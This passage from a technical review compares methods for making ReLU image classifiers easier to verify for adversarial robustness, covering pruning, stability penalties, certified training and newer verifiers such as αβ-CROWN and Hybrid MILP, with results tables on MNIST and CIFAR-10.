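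Much of the fall in solve time came from images that no longer timed out. If the means cover all test images, timeouts contributed 16.6 of the 22.0 seconds before small-weight pruning and 7.0 of the 11.7 seconds afterwards. This 9.6-second drop accounts for nearly all of the 10.3 seconds saved. Solving each linear program faster can noticeably raise the certified fraction when many images need only a little longer than the time limit, as it did here, from 82.17% to 89.13%.

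ReLU pruning again reduced the number of 0/1 variables. It removed 45% of the remaining unstable units and roughly halved build time, solve time and timeouts. In a separate test on an adversarially trained MNIST network, Xiao and colleagues could remove some units that rarely switched without lowering test accuracy or accuracy under a PGD attack.

The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps. Small-weight pruning would probably achieve less on a network without ℓ1 regularisation, because fewer weights would fall below the cut-off. ReLU pruning could add little to the certified fraction because only a few images were still undecided when it was applied. Xiao and colleagues did not test the methods separately, and each row describes a single network.

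With the same three methods, the verifier still certified only 7.09% of the test images in the hardest CIFAR-10 test (ε = 8/255) and timed out on 26.37%. No CIFAR-10 network without the sparsity methods is available for comparison, so their contribution on that dataset is unknown.

### Pruning until the network suffers

Tjeng and colleagues had already tried pruning a finished network without any retraining. They took their MNIST network with one hidden layer, which had the most timeouts, and kept the limit at 1,200 seconds. Many of its weights were close to zero. In each layer they zeroed a chosen share of the smallest weights and scaled up the rest to keep the sum of absolute weights the same. (Skipping the rescaling made no appreciable difference to verification times or test errors.)

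| Zeroed, hidden layer | Zeroed, output layer | Test error | Lower bound on adversarial error | Upper bound on adversarial error | Timeouts | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.18% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 16.45% | 312.4 |
| 50% | 25% | 4.22% | 14.60% | 25.25% | 10.65% | 196.0 |
| 80% | 25% | 4.22% | 15.03% | 18.26% | 3.23% | 69.7 |
| 90% | 25% | 4.93% | 17.97% | 18.76% | 0.79% | 22.2 |

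Timeouts and mean time fell at every step. Here the verifier also became much faster on the images it did decide, averaging about 13 seconds per image for the most heavily pruned network, compared with 138 for the original.

The certified fraction, which is 100% minus the upper bound on the error, peaked at 81.74% in the third row. It fell to 81.24% in the fourth row, even though the verifier decided almost every image, because the lower bound on the error rose from 15.03% to 17.97%. The lower bound is the share of images that were misclassified or for which the verifier found a counterexample. The third network would be as vulnerable to attack as the fourth only if at least 294 of its 323 undecided images had counterexamples, so the last round of pruning almost certainly made the network less robust. It also raised the test error.

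The first three rows are less conclusive. The original network's true error is between 14.36% and 30.81%, and the third network's is between 15.03% and 18.26%, so the third could be more robust than the original or slightly less robust. Someone who needs proofs would still have reason to prefer the third network, because the verifier can certify far more of its answers.

Tjeng and colleagues expected that a more careful method, such as ℓ1 regularisation during training or pruning followed by retraining, would speed up verification as much while losing less accuracy. The four-step experiment is consistent with this, since its accuracy losses were small, but it used a different architecture and training method.

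### Evidence from other optimisation problems

Much of the recent work on sparse networks and mixed-integer programs comes from engineers, who train a small network to imitate a slow simulation, encode it in a mixed-integer program with the same four inequalities per unit, and search for the best operating conditions. These networks often have only a few inputs, and the solver searches the whole input range instead of a small region around one image. The results are therefore evidence about how sparsity speeds up the solver, but not about certified fractions.

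*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* tests more than 1,000 networks, with five training runs per configuration and two solvers. Pruning sped up solving by one to four orders of magnitude, with larger gains on larger networks. To investigate why, the paper compares removing single weights with removing whole units. Removing 80% of the weights eliminated only 13% to 32% of the 0/1 variables, depending on the architecture, because a unit disappears only if it loses all its connections. Removing 60% of the units eliminated 56% to 61% of these variables.

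Pruning also narrowed the bounds, most of all in deep networks. In a network with 20 hidden layers of 102 units, the average width of the interval bounds was about 10¹⁰ before pruning. The strongest method, which combined unit removal with a penalty designed for it, reduced this width by up to ten orders of magnitude. The MNIST networks above have at most three hidden layers, so interval errors compound over far fewer layers.

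In the paper, networks trained with an ℓ2 penalty before pruning gave an equal or better trade-off between accuracy and solving time than those trained with ℓ1, the penalty usually preferred. With λ = 0.0001 and weight pruning, the median increase in average relative error was 0.50 percentage points for ℓ2 and 8.39 for ℓ1. However, the ℓ1 networks faced a heavier penalty at the same λ, because the absolute value of a weight well below 1 is much larger than its square. The comparison across all strengths is fairer, but it covers only three values of λ. Nobody has shown that ℓ2 would do as well for an adversarially trained classifier, and the paper treats the choice of penalty as specific to each problem.

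*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that resembles ReLU pruning. It takes units that are almost always off, adjusts their constants so that they are always off, and then deletes them. It also merges units that switch on and off together, and makes units that are almost always on permanently on. On a chemical plant design problem, this cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. Such a small error may be acceptable in a design problem, but for certification the simplified network needs its own proof.

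### Proofs do not carry over to the original network

A pruned network can still help to disprove the robustness of the original. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the solver on a pruned copy and tried every candidate it found on the original network. If the original also scored the wrong class higher than the correct one, the candidate was a counterexample. They tested this on 160 problems, with a 300-second limit, using small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. With 90% of the weights removed and no retraining, this was faster than searching the original directly in 92.5% of cases.

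Some pruned copies led to counterexamples even though they classified barely better than guessing. Retraining them usually took more time than it saved. But proving that a pruned copy has no counterexample doesn't prove that the original has none, because their scores may differ at any point in the perturbation set. The method can therefore raise the lower bound on a network's adversarial error, but it can't raise the certified fraction.

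A proof for the original network does not automatically hold for the compressed one either. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses parts of the original proof after a verified network has been compressed, either by pruning or by storing its weights with fewer digits. The method extracts from that proof minimal combinations of on/off unit states that rule out a violation. If "unit 1 off" is enough to rule one out, for example, the verifier can skip every case in which unit 1 is off. Li and Li report that many of these combinations remained valid after compression and that reusing them saved considerable time on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks. The verifier still has to recheck each combination on the compressed network, because even a small change in the weights can make a previously impossible violation possible.

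## What does training for stable units add, and what does it cost?

Sparse weights make units stable only indirectly, by narrowing their bounds. Xiao and colleagues also rewarded stability directly during training. Their stability penalty gives a unit with lower bound l and upper bound u the value

−tanh(1 + l·u)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Training adds up these values over all units, multiplies the sum by a chosen weight, and minimises it together with the error on adversarial examples and the ℓ1 penalty.

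### Why the penalty uses the product of the bounds

If both bounds have the same sign, the unit is stable and l·u is positive. If they straddle zero, l·u is negative. Multiplying only the signs of the bounds would give a perfect indicator, 1 for stable units and −1 for unstable ones, but gradient descent could not use it. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the objective responds to a tiny change in that weight, and a tiny change almost never flips the sign of a bound. Moving a lower bound from −0.5 to −0.4 leaves the indicator at −1, so the gradient is zero. The smooth version responds to such changes:

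| l | u | l·u | Stable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | −25 | no | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | no | 0.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | no | −0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | yes | −0.77 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | yes | −1.00 |

For an unstable unit, the gradient pushes the lower bound l up in proportion to the upper bound u, and pushes u down in proportion to the size of l. With bounds of −0.2 and 1, the push on l is five times as strong as the push on u. The unit therefore tends towards being always on, the nearer of its two stable states.

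The penalty is only a proxy for the number of unstable units, and it can fall without making any unit stable. For example, dividing a unit's constant and incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But bounds of −1 and 1 become −0.1 and 0.1, and the penalty drops from 0 to −0.76. The penalty is also almost flat for units with very wide bounds, so a unit with bounds of −5 and 5 gets almost no gradient from it. One therefore has to count the unstable units after training to find out whether the penalty worked.

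### Computing bounds during training

Training changes the weights, and therefore the bounds, after every small batch of images. Solving linear programs for every unit and image at each step would take far too long, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which is much faster and works well with gradient descent.

Interval bounds always contain a unit's true range, so the penalty applies to every truly unstable unit. It also applies to stable units that appear unstable because their bounds are too wide, which restricts the network for no benefit.

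Xiao and colleagues reduce this overcount by substituting the formula for each always-on unit into the next layer before computing bounds there. They can do this because an always-on unit's output equals its pre-activation. In their example, an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two units with pre-activations x + 2 and 2 − x, and the next layer adds their outputs. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the outputs by [2, 3] and [1, 2], and therefore the sum by [3, 5]. But both units are always on, so the sum is (x + 2) + (2 − x) = 4. The same substitution gave the exact minimum margin of the four-unit network at ε = 0.1.

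The next table compares the average number of unstable units under each kind of bound, for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The control is the network with ℓ1 regularisation and both kinds of pruning.

| Network | Bounds | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Verifier | 61.1 | 185.3 | 31.7 | 278.2 |
| Control | Improved interval | 61.1 | 186.0 | 43.4 | 290.5 |
| Control | Plain interval | 61.1 | 188.4 | 70.0 | 319.5 |
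| With penalty | Verifier | 21.6 | 64.7 | 14.7 | 101.0 |
| With penalty | Improved interval | 21.6 | 64.8 | 19.0 | 105.4 |
| With penalty | Plain interval | 21.6 | 65.3 | 33.5 | 120.5 |

Nearly all of the overcount of unstable units is in the third layer, where plain intervals more than double the count and improved intervals overstate it by up to 37%. Over the whole network, plain intervals overcount by 15% to 19% and improved intervals by about 4%.

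The improved method takes more memory and time than plain intervals because it multiplies whole weight matrices together. Xiao and colleagues used batches of 16 images with it and 128 with plain intervals, and they switched to plain intervals for their largest networks.

The choice of bounds can determine whether the penalty helps. At ε = 0.2 on MNIST, a network trained with plain intervals had more unstable units than the control (217 against 198) and a lower certified fraction (85.54% against 86.45%). A network trained with improved intervals had 108 unstable units and a certified fraction of 89.79%. At ε = 0.1 the choice hardly mattered, and both networks had a certified fraction of 94.3%.

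### What the penalty added to the control

Xiao and colleagues trained one network with the penalty and one without it in each of five settings. All the networks in the next table have ℓ1 regularisation and pruning, and the verifier had 120 seconds per image. The last column gives the lower of two upper bounds on true adversarial accuracy, one from the verifier and one from a PGD attack.

| Dataset, ε | Penalty | Test accuracy | Unstable units | Solve time (s) | Timeouts | Certified fraction | Upper bound |
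|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | no | 98.94% | 278.2 | 6.43 | 2.87% | 91.58% | 94.45% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 98.68% | 101.0 | 0.49 | 0.05% | 94.33% | 94.38% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | no | 98.40% | 198.3 | 9.41 | 4.26% | 86.45% | 90.71% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | yes | 98.10% | 108.4 | 1.13 | 0.19% | 89.79% | 89.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | no | 97.75% | 160.9 | 11.80 | 5.84% | 77.99% | 83.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | yes | 97.33% | 101.5 | 2.78 | 1.02% | 80.68% | 81.70% |
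| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | no | 64.64% | 360.0 | 21.75 | 4.70% | 45.53% | 50.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 61.12% | 234.3 | 13.50 | 1.86% | 45.93% | 47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 665.9 | 82.91 | 26.37% | 7.09% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 54.2 | 22.33 | 2.47% | 20.27% | 22.74% |

The penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. It shortened the build stage much less, so adding the reported build times reduces the overall speed-up to 2.4 to 3.0 times on MNIST and 1.3 to 2.6 times on CIFAR-10.

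The means also count each timeout as 120 seconds. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, timeouts account for about 3.4 seconds of the control's 6.4-second mean and almost none of the penalised network's. The penalised network was 13 times faster with timeouts included, but only about 7 times faster on the images the verifier decided.

The penalty reduced test accuracy by less than half a percentage point on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points at ε = 2/255 and 10.2 points at ε = 8/255. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units. A stable unit acts as a linear function across the perturbation set, so a network with very few unstable units is almost linear around each image.

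### Fewer timeouts or greater robustness?

The certified fraction rose in all five settings, but this does not show that the penalised networks were more robust. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it rose by 2.75 points while timeouts fell by 2.82 points and the upper bound barely changed, so the gain probably came from the verifier finishing more proofs.

In every setting, the range of possible true adversarial accuracies for the penalised network lies inside the range for the control. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the true adversarial accuracy is between 20.27% and 22.74% with the penalty and between 7.09% and 31.28% without it. The control would be the more robust network if more than about 59% of its undecided images were robust, and the penalised network would be more robust if fewer than half of them were.

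The PGD results slightly favour the control at this ε, with an accuracy under attack of 31.28%, compared with 26.78% for the penalised network. PGD overstated the penalised network's true accuracy by 4.0 to 6.5 points. If it overstated the control's by the same amount, the control's true accuracy would be about 25% to 27%. This is weak evidence, because an attack can miss more counterexamples on one network than on another.

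The penalised network is more useful for someone who needs proofs, even though it classifies about 10% fewer test images correctly than the control. The verifier certified half of the penalised network's correct answers, compared with one in seven of the control's.

It is possible to change how many units are stable without changing the network's robustness at all. Suppose a unit is always on, with a pre-activation z between 1 and 3. Its output can also be written as

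z = 2 + max(z − 2, 0) − max(2 − z, 0)

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* presents ReluSplitter, a tool that makes existing test problems harder for verifiers by replacing a stable unit with two unstable ones. The network still computes the same function, so the correct answer to every problem stays the same. Any fall in the certified fraction is therefore because the problems are harder to verify, not because the network is less robust.

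### Heavier penalties and larger networks

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues also tried a penalty weight of 0.0005, about four times the one used for the table. The resulting network had 16% as many unstable units as a network trained without the penalty and was 65 times faster to verify, but its test accuracy was 1.00 point lower. The extra speed could add almost nothing to the certified fraction, because the lighter penalty had already reduced timeouts to 0.05% of images. A heavier penalty is more useful when many images still time out, as long as the loss of accuracy doesn't outweigh the gain.

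They also applied the penalty to a larger architecture with six hidden layers and, on MNIST, 48,064 units. They verified only the first 1,000 test images because the build stage was slow. At ε = 0.1, the network had about 120 unstable units per image, and the verifier decided every image, certifying 95.60%. Solving took 0.27 seconds on average, but building the program took 157 seconds.

At ε = 0.3, the certified fraction was 59.60% for the larger network and 80.68% for the smaller one. The larger network could still be the more robust of the two, since its accuracy under PGD (93.25% against 92.05%) and the verifier's upper bound (83.70% against 81.70%) were both higher. But it had 251 unstable units per image, and the verifier timed out on 24.1% of the images. Training with plain intervals may also have contributed to the low certified fraction, since plain intervals did worse than improved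 intervals on the smaller network at the same ε.

### Training on a bound for the margin

The stability penalty acts on units inside the network, whereas certified training minimises a bound on the worst-case error in the network's output. Tjeng and colleagues verified early examples of certified training, networks which had been trained on LP and SDP bounds.

Interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds, but training on those bounds changes the weights that make them loose. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that with a suitable loss and training schedule, networks adapt until the interval bound is tight. They reported better verified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than more sophisticated methods had achieved.

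According to Xiao and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues combined this training with MILP verification. The combination works well because an exact verifier can certify robust inputs whose interval bound is still negative. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019), a later version of the same work, describes networks trained with such bounds as "intrinsically easier to verify".

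Certified training was already a strong competitor when Xiao and colleagues introduced their penalty. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they list a network by Wong and colleagues with 68.28% test accuracy and a certified fraction of 53.89%, compared with 61.12% and 45.93% for their own penalised network. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they call their certified fraction of 80.68% the best so far, but their comparison also includes 82.00% for a network by Mirman and colleagues, measured on 500 images.

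The stability penalty's advantage is that it doesn't tie the network to one certification method. Xiao and colleagues cite a test of two networks, each trained for a different certification method. When researchers swapped the methods, less than 10% of inputs could be certified for either network. An exact verifier gives correct answers however the network was trained, although training still affects how long it takes.

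Certified training can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran αβ-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 units that had been through certified training at ε = 8/255. The verifier took 2 seconds per image and left none undecided, but the network classified only 29% of images correctly. An MNIST network with 500 units and no certified training had 99% accuracy. Attacks showed that at most 90% of images could be robust, but αβ-CROWN certified only 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The datasets and values of ε differ, so the accuracies are not directly comparable.

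### Other ways to make units stable

*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) compares the stability penalty with two newer methods. Bias shaping changes only a unit's constant. If the unit's bounds are −0.2 and 2.2, it adds 0.2, which moves the bounds to 0 and 2.4 and makes the unit always on. Stable pruning removes units that are almost always off, and further training lets the remaining units compensate.

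They combined each method with six ways of estimating which units are unstable, from sampled inputs to interval arithmetic and tighter linear bounds. They tested the 18 combinations with three verifiers and a limit of 300 seconds. The best combinations solved up to 5.92 times as many problems, or made verification up to 14 times faster, without losing test accuracy. Giving up about one point of accuracy could make verification more than 30 times faster.

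These are the best results from many combinations, so a user who picks one combination in advance should expect smaller gains. On a CIFAR-10 network where most units were already stable, the best method that preserved accuracy raised the share of stable units by only about one percentage point. Most methods added little training time, but training with both the stability penalty and the tightest bounds took more than five times as long as ordinary training.

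The number of solved problems also differs from the certified fraction because it includes counterexamples. Xu and colleagues chose values of ε at which proofs and counterexamples were about equally common. Their results therefore show that stable units help verifiers reach an answer, but not how many more inputs the verifiers certify.

### Comparing activations instead of bounds

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids computing bounds during training. For each image, the method searches the perturbation set for the version that most changes the units' behaviour, then trains the network to make the pre-activations for the two images more alike.

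The method measures likeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is smooth, but it can miss a unit that switches on or off. If two units have pre-activations of 10 and 0.1 on the original image and 10 and −0.1 on the changed one, the similarity is 0.9998 although the second unit has switched off. The search also tests only some points in the perturbation set, so unlike interval bounds, it can overlook an unstable unit.

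Liu and colleagues used αβ-CROWN to compare this method with the stability penalty on several networks. The next table shows results for an MNIST network with 4,804 units, the same number as in Xiao and colleagues' smaller architecture. Liu and colleagues trained it at ε = 0.3 and verified 1,000 images at each ε with a limit of 120 seconds. Test accuracy was 98.9% with the stability penalty and 98.8% with the consistency method.

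| ε | Training | Accuracy under PGD | Stable units | Certified fraction | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stability penalty | 97.7% | 68.0% | 96.4% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | Consistency | 97.7% | 84.7% | 97.2% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | Stability penalty | 95.0% | 25.2% | 79.0% | 28.0 |
| 0.2 | Consistency | 95.6% | 64.5% | 92.2% | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | Stability penalty | 89.3% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 94.3 |
| 0.3 | Consistency | 91.3% | 47.8% | 60.1% | 47.8 |

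At ε = 0.3, the consistency method does much better than the stability penalty in the table, but the penalty did far worse here than in Xiao and colleagues' original experiments. The table therefore does not show that the consistency method beats their full training method. Their penalised network had about 98% stable units at this ε, and an older verifier with the same time limit certified 80.68% of images, more than the consistency method achieved. The difference may come from the ℓ1 regularisation and pruning they used alongside the penalty. Their network also had lower test accuracy, at 97.33%.

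Combining the two methods raised the certified fraction at ε = 0.3 from 7.0% to 79.4%, but lowered test accuracy by 3.5 points. The certified fraction is close to Xiao and colleagues', but test accuracy is lower than theirs.

A higher share of stable units did not always lead to more certified images. For one Fashion-MNIST network at ε = 0.3, 12.6% of units were stable after training with the stability penalty, compared with 57.4% with the consistency method. Yet αβ-CROWN certified 30.0% of images with the stability penalty and 17.4% with the consistency method. Accuracy under PGD was almost the same, at 58.9% and 59.5% respectively, so a difference in robustness probably doesn't explain the gap.

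A network with a high share of stable units can still have too many unstable ones for the verifier to handle. On the larger MNIST architecture at ε = 0.3, the consistency method made 52.5% of the 48,064 units stable, which left about 22,800 unstable units per image, and the verifier certified none of the images.

On CIFAR-10, the best method depended on ε. Liu and colleagues trained a small network at 8/255 and verified 200 images with a limit of 180 seconds. The certified fraction was 7.5% with the consistency method and 1.0% with the stability penalty. At 2/255, the stability penalty gave both a higher certified fraction (48.5% against 42.0%) and higher test accuracy (56.0% against 51.8%).

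To compare methods at similar accuracy, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks to stay within a set distance of an ordinary network's test accuracy. At ε = 2/255, the consistency method gave the highest certified fractions in these comparisons. Matching accuracy makes this better evidence for the method, because a network that trades accuracy for stability has no automatic advantage.

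### When retraining is not possible

All of these methods require special training. Liao and colleagues point out that users may lack the training data or be unable to fit such training into their workflow. The verifier must then handle whatever unstable units the network already has.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a way to use stability without retraining the network. During the search, its verifier, VeriStable, looks for units that become stable within a given case, like the second unit of the two-unit network when x is at most 0, so that it can avoid splitting on them.

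## How far have newer verifiers moved the limit?

When nobody can retrain a network, a better verifier is the main way to decide more inputs in the same time. Search time is roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the time per node, and researchers have worked on both since 2017. The two-unit network from earlier is enough to illustrate most of their methods. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its margin is

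0.25 + y₁ − y₂, with y₁ = max(x, 0) and y₂ = max(x − 0.2, 0)

The true minimum is 0.25, but the relaxation gives −0.15, so the basic encoding needs at least one split.

### Tighter encodings

The triangle relaxation uses only a unit's pre-activation. Anderson and colleagues' encoding also uses the separate inputs that make it up. It keeps one 0/1 variable a per unit but adds many more inequalities. Take a unit with pre-activation b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where every weight is positive and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. For every subset S of the inputs, the output y must satisfy

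y ≤ (sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − a)) over S) + a(b + sum of wᵢuᵢ over the other inputs)

For a negative weight, lᵢ and uᵢ swap places. If S is empty or contains every input, the result is one of the two upper inequalities of the basic encoding with interval bounds. The other subsets give new inequalities. In the earlier example, with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and both inputs between 0 and 1, these are

y ≤ x₁ − 0.5a and y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a

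At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the second one forces a to be 0, because y cannot be negative. The output is then correctly 0, whereas the triangle allowed 0.25.

A unit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ such inequalities, too many to write down. The solver therefore starts with a few, solves the relaxation, and adds an inequality only if the solution violates it. Finding the most violated one takes only n comparisons, because each input can be considered separately. An input belongs in S if its term in the first sum is smaller than its term in the second.

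In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) eliminated the variable a from the relaxation. In the example, adding y ≤ 0.5a to y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a gives y ≤ 0.5x₂, which contains only the input and output. Verifiers that propagate bounds without a mixed-integer solver can use inequalities of this form too.

Neither method helps with the two-unit network. Each unit has a single input, so the only subsets of inputs are the two that give the basic encoding. The relaxation's error comes from treating y₁ and y₂ separately although both depend on x, and no inequality that involves only one unit can remove it.

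### Bound propagation instead of linear programs

αβ-CROWN, which has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021, avoids solving a linear program at each node. It encloses each unstable unit between two lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is y ≥ αz, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear lower bound on the margin. For the two-unit network, this is

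margin ≥ 0.25 + αx − 0.4(x + 1) = −0.15 + (α − 0.4)x

The lowest value for x between −1 and 1 is −0.15 − |α − 0.4|. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of −0.55 and α = 1 gives −0.75, but α = 0.4 gives −0.15, the same as the linear program's. αβ-CROWN improves the values of α by gradient ascent. Every value gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop at any time.

A second set of multipliers, β, accounts for splits. In the node where the first unit is off, y₁ = 0 and x ≤ 0, so the bound is −0.15 − 0.4x. Over the whole box its minimum is −0.55, at x = 1, but this node excludes that point. Since x ≤ 0, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid, and β = 0.4 raises the minimum to −0.15.

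All of this is matrix arithmetic, so a GPU can process many nodes at once. Liao and colleagues used batches of 512 or 1,024 in their tests. They also reproduce results for CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 units, at ε = 2/255. Attacks showed that at most 65% of the images could be robust.

| Method | Certified fraction | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-FO (semidefinite relaxation) | 32.8% | over 25 hours |
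| PRIMA (joint bounds on groups of units) | 38% | 344 s |
| β-CROWN | 46.5% | 32 s |
| GCP-CROWN (β-CROWN with cuts) | 48.5% | 58 s |

β-CROWN, which had a limit of 90 seconds per image, certified 8.5 percentage points more than PRIMA in less than a tenth of the time.

### Cuts and joint bounds

A cut is an inequality that every permitted 0/1 solution satisfies but the relaxed solution does not. In the earlier problem of maximising 5x + 3y subject to 3x + 3y ≤ 4, x and y cannot both be 1, so x + y ≤ 1 is a cut. Adding this cut makes the relaxation's optimum 5, at x = 1, y = 0. This is a permitted 0/1 solution, so the solver no longer has to split.

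*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which takes the cutting planes that a mixed-integer solver routinely generates and adds them to bound propagation using additional multipliers. On CNN-B-Adv, these cuts raised the certified fraction by two percentage points but nearly doubled the mean verification time.

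BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues published in 2024, derives cuts from the search. Suppose a relaxation proves that no counterexample exists at the node where units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off. This gives the cut a₁ + a₂ + (1 − a₃) ≤ 2. The cut doesn't help in the rest of the tree, where every remaining case already differs in at least one of the three units. BICCOS therefore tries to drop some of the units. If the proof still works with only units 1 and 2 fixed, the cut becomes a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, so unit 2 must be off in every remaining case where unit 1 is on.

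Joint bounds relate the outputs of several units without any 0/1 variables. In the two-unit network, y₂ ≤ y₁ for every x, and adding this inequality to the relaxation gives a minimum margin of 0.25 without a split. Computing joint bounds for every unit of a large network takes too long. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore compute them only for a small set of units, which they choose with the rules verifiers normally use to decide where to split.

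They added the method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. The modified version solved 49% more queries than plain Marabou and took 17% less time. Marabou is a weak baseline, though, so the gain may not carry over to faster verifiers. On a 500-unit MNIST network that Liao and colleagues tested, Marabou certified 28% of images with a limit of 10,000 seconds, while αβ-CROWN certified 33% with a limit of 10 seconds.

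### Shrinking the region

αβ-CROWN used to compute the bounds on hidden units once, before the search, because recomputing them at every node took too long. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable units, where it can take 10 seconds per node. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, keeps each unit's linear bounds as functions of the input, shrinks the region, and evaluates the same functions on the smaller region. This takes 0.3 seconds.

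A verifier can shrink the region by discarding inputs that the current bounds already prove safe. In the two-unit network, α = 0 gives margin ≥ −0.15 − 0.4x, which is positive for x < −0.375, and α = 1 gives margin ≥ −0.15 + 0.6x, which is positive for x > 0.25. Any counterexample must therefore lie between −0.375 and 0.25. On this interval, the second pre-activation lies between −0.575 and 0.05, so the upper bound of its triangle relaxation becomes y₂ ≤ 0.08x + 0.03. The relaxed minimum rises from −0.15 to 0.22, which proves robustness without a split.

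Splits also shrink the region. Suppose two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a split adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.6. Relaxed clipping, the version of the method that needs less computation, reduces each input's range to between 0 and 0.6. For a unit with pre-activation 1 − x₁ − x₂, this raises the lower bound from −1 to −0.2, so the unit is still unstable. Complete clipping uses the constraint itself and raises the lower bound to 0.4, so the unit is always on.

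Complete clipping uses a GPU to solve a small optimisation problem for each unit, without a general-purpose solver. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi with a limit of ten iterations. The bounds were about equally accurate.

αβ-CROWN's developers report that the method more than halved both problem size and total running time when they verified the stability of neural controllers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

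### Fewer 0/1 variables

Liao and colleagues return to mixed-integer programming but give only a few unstable units a binary variable and relax the rest. They compute each unit's bounds layer by layer, solving one small program per bound. On fully connected MNIST networks, these programs have about 50 binary variables for the second hidden layer and fewer for deeper ones.

The method depends on choosing the right units. Liao and colleagues first solve the fully relaxed program and look for units whose relaxed output differs from the true one. In the two-unit network, the relaxed solution is at x = 0 with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.4. The first output is correct, so that unit scores 0. The second should be 0, so that unit scores 0.4. Giving only the second unit a 0/1 variable raises the minimum by exactly 0.4, to the true value of 0.25.

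In larger networks the scores are estimates, but Liao and colleagues prove that these estimates never understate the improvement from a single unit. A unit with a score of 0 can therefore safely stay relaxed. On one CIFAR-10 image, 4 variables chosen by score gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by an earlier rule based on weights and bound widths.

Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, runs αβ-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses partial programs on the images still undecided. The next table compares it with αβ-CROWN run alone for up to 2,000 seconds and with refined β-CROWN, which uses full mixed-integer programs to tighten bounds before the search. Each result covers 100 images, and mean times are in brackets. The certified fractions for the last two verifiers are the upper bound minus the undecided share.

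| Network | Units | ε | Upper bound | αβ-CROWN | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 0.026 | 90% | 40% (1,026 s) | 77% (92 s) | 77% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 96% | 50% (930 s) | 87% (80 s) | 88% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 0.026 | 86% | 28% (1,163 s) | 65% (102 s) | 71% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 0.015 | 91% | 37% (1,083 s) | 75% (83 s) | 83% (78 s) |
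| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 94% | 44% (1,003 s) | – | 84% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 2/255 | 62% | 42% (373 s) | – | 51% (417 s) |

Hybrid MILP certified far more images than αβ-CROWN alone on the MNIST networks, usually in less than a tenth of the time. Its lead over refined β-CROWN was much smaller, and on the first network the two certified the same share of images. Most of the gain on the small networks therefore comes from using mixed-integer programs to tighten the bounds. Solution-aware selection makes this tightening faster and extends it to networks that refined β-CROWN cannot handle.

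Hybrid MILP is not an exact verifier. If it leaves some unstable units relaxed, it may fail to certify a robust input however long it runs.

### Where a full mixed-integer program still helps

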